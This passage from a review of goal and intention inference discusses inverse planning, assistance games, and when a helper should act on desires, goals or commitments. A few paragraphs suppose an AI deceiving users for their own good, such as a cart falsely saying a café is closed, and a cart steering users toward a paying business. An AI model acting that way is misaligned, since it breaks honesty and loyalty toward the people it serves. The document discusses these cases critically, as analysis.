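The replanning rule could still be useful in a model of reconsideration. A modeller could let the agent reconsider its goal whenever it has to search for a new plan, and combine this with a switching cost. On a calm street the agent would never reconsider, because its plan would never fail. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) provides part of such a model. Its particle filter for robots that assist people gives the person's goal a time index and lets the robot add, drop or reweight candidate goals as it watches. But adding a candidate only changes the robot's own list and doesn't model when the person would change goals.

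### Instructions and open-ended goals

The same research group later extended SIPS in two directions, and in both cases it replaced the plan with a policy.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, added speech as evidence about steps that a person has not yet taken. A person in the maze might ask an assistant for "the red key" when there are three. To judge how well these words fit a goal, the observer simulates the next few steps that someone with that goal would take, picks out notable actions such as fetching a key, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to describe them that way.

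The group wrote 30 problems and had 100 people judge 15 each. The model's goal probabilities correlated at 0.93 with people's average judgements. On average, the model assigned the true goal a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for people, 0.55 for a words-only version of the model and 0.31 for an actions-only version. On 25 problems in a household simulator, the model averaged 0.63, compared with 0.37 for the words-only version and 0.25 for the actions-only version.

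The person in this model has a Boltzmann policy that improves at every step as further search refines the estimated distances. Limited search can still cause mistakes, but nothing commits the person to a route they have chosen. Suppose two red keys are equally close and equally useful, and the person announces which one they will fetch. The model treats the announcement and the next action as independent random draws given the policy, so it predicts that the person is equally likely to walk towards either key. An observer who took the announcement as a statement of intent would not make this mistake.

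The other extension removes the fixed list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) includes a Block Words test in which the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks could spell. This left 145 to 807 candidates, depending on the problem. After each move, the observer proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, then discards those that make the moves look irrational. For example, someone who stacks I on N and K may be spelling "pink". If they then put T on top of P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because they would have to take the T off again.

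The test used 16 problems and another 100 people. On a scale where 1 means identical guesses, the overlap between the method's guesses and people's was 0.35, compared with 0.31 for an exact calculation over all the words. The best version kept only two hypotheses at a time. The gain is small, partly because people also differ among themselves. The overlap between two halves of the group was 0.44. The agent still has a single goal from start to finish, so only the observer's list of candidates changes from step to step.

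*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) builds on this work and likewise gives the agent a goal, a belief and a Boltzmann-rational choice at each step, but no plan. Many inferences don't require one. Chandra and colleagues, whose agent also has no lasting plan, inferred from a single snapshot of an agent beside a green key that it was trying to reach the blue gem. An observer can recognise a key as a step towards a gem from the layout of the maze alone.

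### Programs as intentions

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* uses a much richer description of what someone is trying to do. A robot watches one to three demonstrations and infers a short Python program, which takes a scene as input and returns a task with goals, ordered subgoals and constraints. One program specifies the task of putting all the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size, and it also works in a kitchen with different utensils.

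A vision-language model proposes programs that represent possible intentions, and a planner scores each one by how rational the demonstration would be for someone with that intention. A detour counts as evidence for a subgoal only if a more direct route was available. A constraint gains support when few efficient ways of doing the task would satisfy it by chance, as when someone keeps a mug upright all the way to the coaster.

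The scoring also favours strategies that are hard to get wrong. For each strategy, the planner samples many ways of carrying it out, averages exp(−β × cost) over them, counting failures as zero, and converts the average back into a cost. Suppose β = 1 and one strategy succeeds in 1 attempt in 100, at a cost of 1, while another always succeeds at a cost of 2. The first has an effective cost of −ln(0.01 × e⁻¹) ≈ 5.6 and the second has an effective cost of 2, so the observer expects the demonstrator to choose the second.

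In a two-dimensional simulation with 35 sorting tasks, the researchers compared this method with a version that lacked the planner's scores. The table shows how often the inferred program led to the right result in a new scene.

| Tasks and demonstrations | With planner's scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| With counting or conditions, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

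On a real robot arm, the method found the right program for three of four long tasks, whether it saw one demonstration or three. Its success rate in new scenes rose from 42 per cent with one demonstration to 57 per cent with three. Without the planner's scores, it never found the right program and succeeded in 10 per cent of new scenes after three demonstrations. The scores clearly helped, though four tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

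The programs unintentionally make the walker's goal persist, because each one reads the scene only once, at the start. Suppose the program is "go to the nearest café" and the walker starts in cell 4. The program returns the task "reach A", and the observer will expect the walk to end there even if a gust takes the walker to cell 6. If the walker starts in cell 6 on another day, the same program returns "reach B". The method can therefore represent a walker who keeps one goal throughout a walk but chooses again the next day, without adding a switching cost. But it has no rule for running the program again partway through, so it can't represent a walker who reconsiders during the walk.

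*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) also infers Python programs, but scores each action against what the agent observes at that step. A walker running the program "go to the nearest café" would therefore turn round after the gust, unless the program stored the earlier choice.

### Learning intentions from labelled walks

An observer can train a neural network to infer mental states directly, instead of inverting a planner. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated pedestrians who visit 24 places, such as classrooms and food outlets. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. On each walk, the pedestrian chooses a type of activity and then a place of that type that they believe is open.

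The network was trained on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, with labels from the simulator for preferences, beliefs and destinations. It uses a pedestrian's earlier walks to estimate what they prefer and which places they think are open. It then predicts their destination from these estimates and the current walk so far. An observer can edit either estimate and see how the prediction changes.

Halfway through a walk, the network's first choice was right 36 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a hand-built Bayesian model that assumed pedestrians take nearly the shortest route. For pedestrians not in its training data, the network was right 36 per cent of the time and the Bayesian model 40 per cent. Once the whole walk was visible, the Bayesian model was right 93 per cent of the time and the network only 56 per cent, partly because the network averages over all the steps and so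 gives the final position little weight.

Replacing someone's preferences with those typical of another activity raised the predicted probability of that activity's places by about 15 percentage points. Changing beliefs had much less effect. When Doering and colleagues marked the true destination as closed, its probability fell by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. It should have dropped to zero, because nobody in the simulator goes to a place they believe is closed. Removing the belief estimate changed prediction accuracy by less than one point.

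Doering and colleagues describe an intention as a committed plan, but in their model it is effectively a destination. Each simulated pedestrian picks one place per walk and never reconsiders, so the network has no examples of people keeping or abandoning a choice under pressure. The model's contribution is to separate the destination from the preferences and beliefs behind it, which lets an observer represent two people who want the same things but go to different places.

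### Building the domain model and guessing the planner

SIPS needs a hand-written domain model that includes every action's preconditions and effects, and the choice of facts affects the result. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) reports that inverse planning was more accurate when it simulated the physics of a scene than when it used only facts such as whether one object touches another. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* has a program write each task specification, but it still relies on a fixed planner, which in the experiments could only pick up, move and place objects. *AutoToM* (2025) automatically proposes which mental variables a situation calls for and adjusts the model as it goes.

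The observer also has to guess how the agent plans. In one of the 2020 robustness tests, agents in Block Words used an informative estimate of the remaining cost. SIPS ranked the true goal first in 77 per cent of cases when it assumed the same estimate, but in only 33 per cent when it assumed a cruder one that counts the unfinished parts of the goal. Wrong guesses about the search budget lowered accuracy much less.

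The same behaviour can come from different combinations of goal and planner, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified for rewards. The agent that went back for the second key may have wanted the blue gem all along and planned badly. It may also have set out for the yellow gem and changed its mind at the first door. SIPS always infers the first explanation, because its agents can reach the end of an incomplete plan but can't change their goal.

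## What a helper should act on: desires, goals or commitments

An observer can leave several explanations of a walk open, but a machine that helps may have to act before it knows which one is right. Suppose that the walker on the street with two cafés stepped left from cell 5, a gust carried them to cell 6, and they have just turned left again. A self-driving cart offers them a lift. It moves at walking pace, so each cell still has a cost of 1, and it has to choose a destination.

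A cart that assumes the walker likes both cafés equally drives to B, which is two steps nearer. A cart that takes the turn as a sign of preference drives to A, and does the same the next morning, when the walker starts in cell 6 and has not yet chosen a café. A cart that infers a commitment drives to A today and to B the next morning. The table shows the walker's loss, in steps, from each cart's mistakes, assuming a switching cost of five steps for a walker who has settled on A.

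| The walker | Cart assumes equal liking (B, then B) | Cart infers a preference (A, then A) | Cart infers a commitment (A, then B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled on A without preferring it | 3 today | 2 tomorrow | 0 |
| Prefers A by four steps | 2 today, 2 tomorrow | 0 | 2 tomorrow |
| Likes both equally and turned left by mistake | 0 | 2 today, 2 tomorrow | 2 today |

A cart that wrongly infers a preference repeats its mistake every morning that the walker starts nearer to B. If it sets off before the walker has moved, it never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake. A cart that draws no lasting conclusion can wait each morning to see which way the walker goes.

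The 3 in the first row depends on what the switching cost consists of. If it is the effort of comparing the cafés again, the cart has already done that, and the walker may be glad to hear that B is nearer. If it comes from having a friend waiting at A, it remains no matter who drives.

The cart could ask the walker, but that would be an interruption. Players in Cheng and colleagues' navigation game persisted less after a pause and more with a stranger in the room. Those experiments didn't include a helper, but they suggest that asking the walker, or even standing nearby, could change how much the walker persists.

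### The case for each target

The best reason to act on desires is that people commit to mistaken plans, such as the cook's plan to thicken a sauce with baking soda. Knowing what someone desires also helps when a plan fails. If A has closed, a helper that knows the walker wanted a quiet hour can suggest the library, while one that knows only the destination has no basis for suggesting an alternative.

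A goal is easier to infer than a desire and is often enough for a helper to act on. In the maze used to test Sequential Inverse Plan Search, a helper that has recognised the blue gem as the goal can fetch the forgotten key without knowing how much the agent values gems. But some decisions depend on how much the agent values the goal. For example, a cart that knows only that the walker is going to A can't judge whether they would pay a toll to arrive sooner.

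The case for acting on commitments rests largely on things the helper can't see. Since settling on A, the walker may have invited a friend there and arranged to collect a parcel next door. The cart can detect that a change of destination would save two steps, but it doesn't know about these plans. Because people build further plans on their intentions, abandoning an intention can become more disruptive over time even if the desire behind it stays the same.

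People also want to decide for themselves when to reconsider. A helper that served Ulysses's strongest desire when he heard the Sirens would have untied him. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that aligning a system with a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. It adds that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't prove that a system respects them, since it can also shape what they come to want. A cart that takes the walker to B every day may get them into the habit of going there, which would make its original guess look correct.

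Often a helper doesn't have to choose between these targets. It can tell the cook about cornflour, or the walker that A has a brass band playing, and leave the decision to them. The choice matters most when the helper can't consult the person or when asking would disrupt what they are doing.

### Helping as a game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a formal model of helping that researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world, and at each step both receive the reward

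R(*s*, *a*ʜ, *a*ʀ; θ),

where *a*ʜ and *a*ʀ are their actions and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as the human acts. It doesn't copy the human's desires: a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want some itself.

Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items of office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips. The robot infers that paperclips matter more and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9, although 50 of each would be worth 50. If the human makes one of each instead,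 their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot can infer that the two kinds matter about equally. Standard IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, so a robot using it would misread this choice.

Intentions fit awkwardly into this model. Both players see the state, and θ is hidden but never changes. The walker's target is hidden and can change along the way, so it fits neither the state nor θ. A modeller could let θ mean "A this morning". The robot would then help the walker reach A after the gust, but it couldn't represent a walker who reconsiders. The walker could instead announce the target, which would make it part of the visible state.

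Letting the hidden target change would also undermine a useful result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve, but the proof relies on θ being the human's only private information.

Even so, assistance games are hard to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) exactly solves a class of problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated games in which both parties learn. Its algorithms approach a guarantee of 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best joint policy's reward, and the paper shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Its bound on losses includes a term for the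 number of times the jointly planned policy switches. This fits Bratman's view that settled plans make coordination easier.

### A helper that infers a blueprint

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. The human sees a blueprint of a house, and the helper has to infer it from what the human builds. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a reward of 1, and each incorrect one earns −1. The helper uses a neural network to predict the human's actions and the rewards, then searches through possible moves.

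On houses the helper had not seen in training, a simulated human working alone completed 70.8 per cent of the blueprint with 200 block actions. With the helper, the simulated human completed 79.8 per cent with 158 actions. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the helper, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The helper could also learn from corrections. After it built the walls too high and a player removed one extra block, it removed the rest.

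Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the human's choices depend only on the current state of the game and the blueprint. The blueprint never changes, so the helper doesn't have to deal with someone who changes their mind about the roof. The helper also doesn't represent the human's decision to do the windows next. This omission hardly matters in a game where a correct block earns the same reward whoever places it, but it could matter to someone who was looking forward to doing the windows.

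### Preferences as evidence

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a general-purpose assistant should not take a person's preferences as its target. One of their reasons is that ordinary reward functions can't easily express preferences that extend over time, such as wanting to keep a promise. They note that researchers could instead follow Bratman and represent intentions as partial plans.

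Preferences can also be incomplete. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure life without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. Preferences also change, and not only because people become better informed. When someone adopts a new way of life, an assistant can't decide whether to serve their old or new preferences by looking at those preferences alone.

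Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards. Preferences are then evidence about how to help. A good assistant remains unsure what the person wants and helps them with hard choices without deciding for them. It also considers other people and respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request.

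A cart built on this ideal would probably mention that B is nearer and let the walker choose. The ideal is less helpful with Ulysses, because respecting his autonomy could mean obeying either his earlier order or his present one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people readily trade one value against another, such as travel planning. A lift to a café looks like such a task unless the walker has promised to meet a friend there, which would bring back the problem they identify.

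They also suggest that an observer should assume people use their limited thinking time sensibly, which may avoid the ambiguity between preferences and irrationality that Armstrong and Mindermann described. In the street example, however, this assumption favours the explanation that the walker persists to save effort. A helper that adopts it will tend to mention B, even to a walker who had good reason to consider the matter settled.

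*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* builds on this critique. It reviews 94 papers and finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

### Replies to the assistant ideal

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that the standards for a role can themselves conflict in ways that leave no best option, so the original problem returns. It also predicts that preference data will remain important, because such data are plentiful and the alternatives are less democratic, since they depend more on experts.

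The same paper explains why a single choice is such weak evidence. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily because the two were not comparable, or may have come to prefer it after further thought. The walker on the street may also be unable to rank the options, for example if A is quiet and B is sociable. Being two steps nearer then need not make B the better choice. Continuing to A would be reasonable, but so would switching to B, so incomparability explains why persistence is permissible but not why it is common. It also can't explain Cheng and colleagues' results, because their restaurants were interchangeable.

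Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree that preferences are the wrong target but distrust negotiation because people with harmful values would take part. They instead propose a fixed minimum, under which an AI system should aim to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

The honesty requirement matters for a helper that acts on desires. Kazeev and Phan point out that a system judged only by outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by leaving out facts so that someone abandons a doomed business plan. Similarly, a cart that was sure the walker would be happier at B could falsely say that A was closed. Their proposal would let the cart emphasise B's advantages but not lie, however much the lie would help the walker.

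*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour because users come to rely on systems that the developers control. If café B paid the cart's maker for every customer, the cart might take the walker to the wrong place even if its inference about them was correct.

### How sure the system is and how settled the person is

If the priors are equal and β = 1, a walker who has taken two steps left is going to A with a probability of about 98 per cent. That probability is the same whether the walker has a friend waiting at A or would happily go elsewhere. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to this difference between a system's confidence and a user's commitment.

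A review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, mainly for writing, coding and design, classified how each system treats what the user wants. One of its six categories is commitment, which covers whether a system treats a request as a desire or an intention. A system may weigh a desire against other things or satisfy it in part, but it is expected to carry out an intention. Almost all the systems acted on anything the user communicated, without making this distinction.

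One assistant in the review, GUM, watches how someone uses a computer, proposes what they are trying to do, and revises its confidence as it observes more. This is close to Bayesian goal recognition, and the confidence doesn't measure how firmly the person has decided. Another, PrISM-Observer, uses a smartwatch to track a routine procedure and intervenes when the wearer skips a step or does one out of order. Its reminders help someone who forgot a step but are unnecessary for someone who skipped it deliberately.

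Ram and colleagues suggest that a system should offer a preview when an intention is likely but tentative, and may act when the user is firmly committed. Users could also mark a request as provisional or commit to only parts of it, so the system wouldn't need to infer commitment from behaviour. But firm commitment isn't always a reason to act, because the cook may be firmly committed to using the baking soda.

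The review also warns that people may come to regard a system's suggestion as their own idea. A later observer would then find a genuine commitment but no sign that it came from the system. Ram and colleagues recommend keeping a record of who contributed what.

The review is limited evidence about assistants in general. It excluded systems for monitoring and operational control, and it classified papers' descriptions of systems without testing how the systems behave.

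### When a language model settles on a move

The observed agent can also be an AI. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the language model gpt-oss-20b in a nine-by-nine grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points, made the model choose a move at each one, and recorded the probability of each of the four directions. They define *action commitment* as the earliest point after which the most probable move stays the same until the reasoning ends.

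Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. Before that point, the preferred move changed six times on average. The probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. When the model also stated a decision in its text, the forced choices had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

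The definition gives every decision a commitment point, even one where the preferred move keeps changing until the end. Better evidence that the model settles is that the chance of a change between consecutive test points fell from 13.3 per cent in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9 per cent in the last.

This stability differs from commitment in Bratman's sense, mainly because it concerns a single move and lasts only until the model makes it. Bratman's intentions last through other decisions and limit what the person considers in the meantime. At each step, the model's input included the whole grid and whether it had the key, but none of its earlier positions, moves or reasoning. If such a model settled on "left" in cell 5 and a gust carried it to cell 6, it would reason from scratch, as if it had started there.

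The model's choices were also easy to change. When the researchers added a sentence to its reasoning asserting that the second most probable move was correct, the model always switched if the eventual move had a probability below 0.7. It still switched in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more, whereas a neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 per cent of cases overall. An intention should resist an unsupported assertion. But the sentence appeared in the model's own reasoning, so it may be more like a sudden thought than advice from someone else.

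Okcu and colleagues also used a simple form of IRL to infer how the model valued each state. These values predicted 45 per cent of held-out moves, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four directions. The model had no memory of earlier steps, so a poor fit between rewards and behaviour is not enough to show that an agent has a lasting intention.

Okcu and colleagues use "commitment" as an operational term and caution against reading it as evidence of intentionality. To look for commitment closer to Bratman's sense, an experimenter could give an agent a record of its earlier moves and reasoning, introduce a drift, and compare that agent with one that starts in the same cell without the record. A third agent should receive a record that mentions café A just as often but contains no decision to go there. Otherwise, the first agent might return to A only because its record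 mentions A so often.
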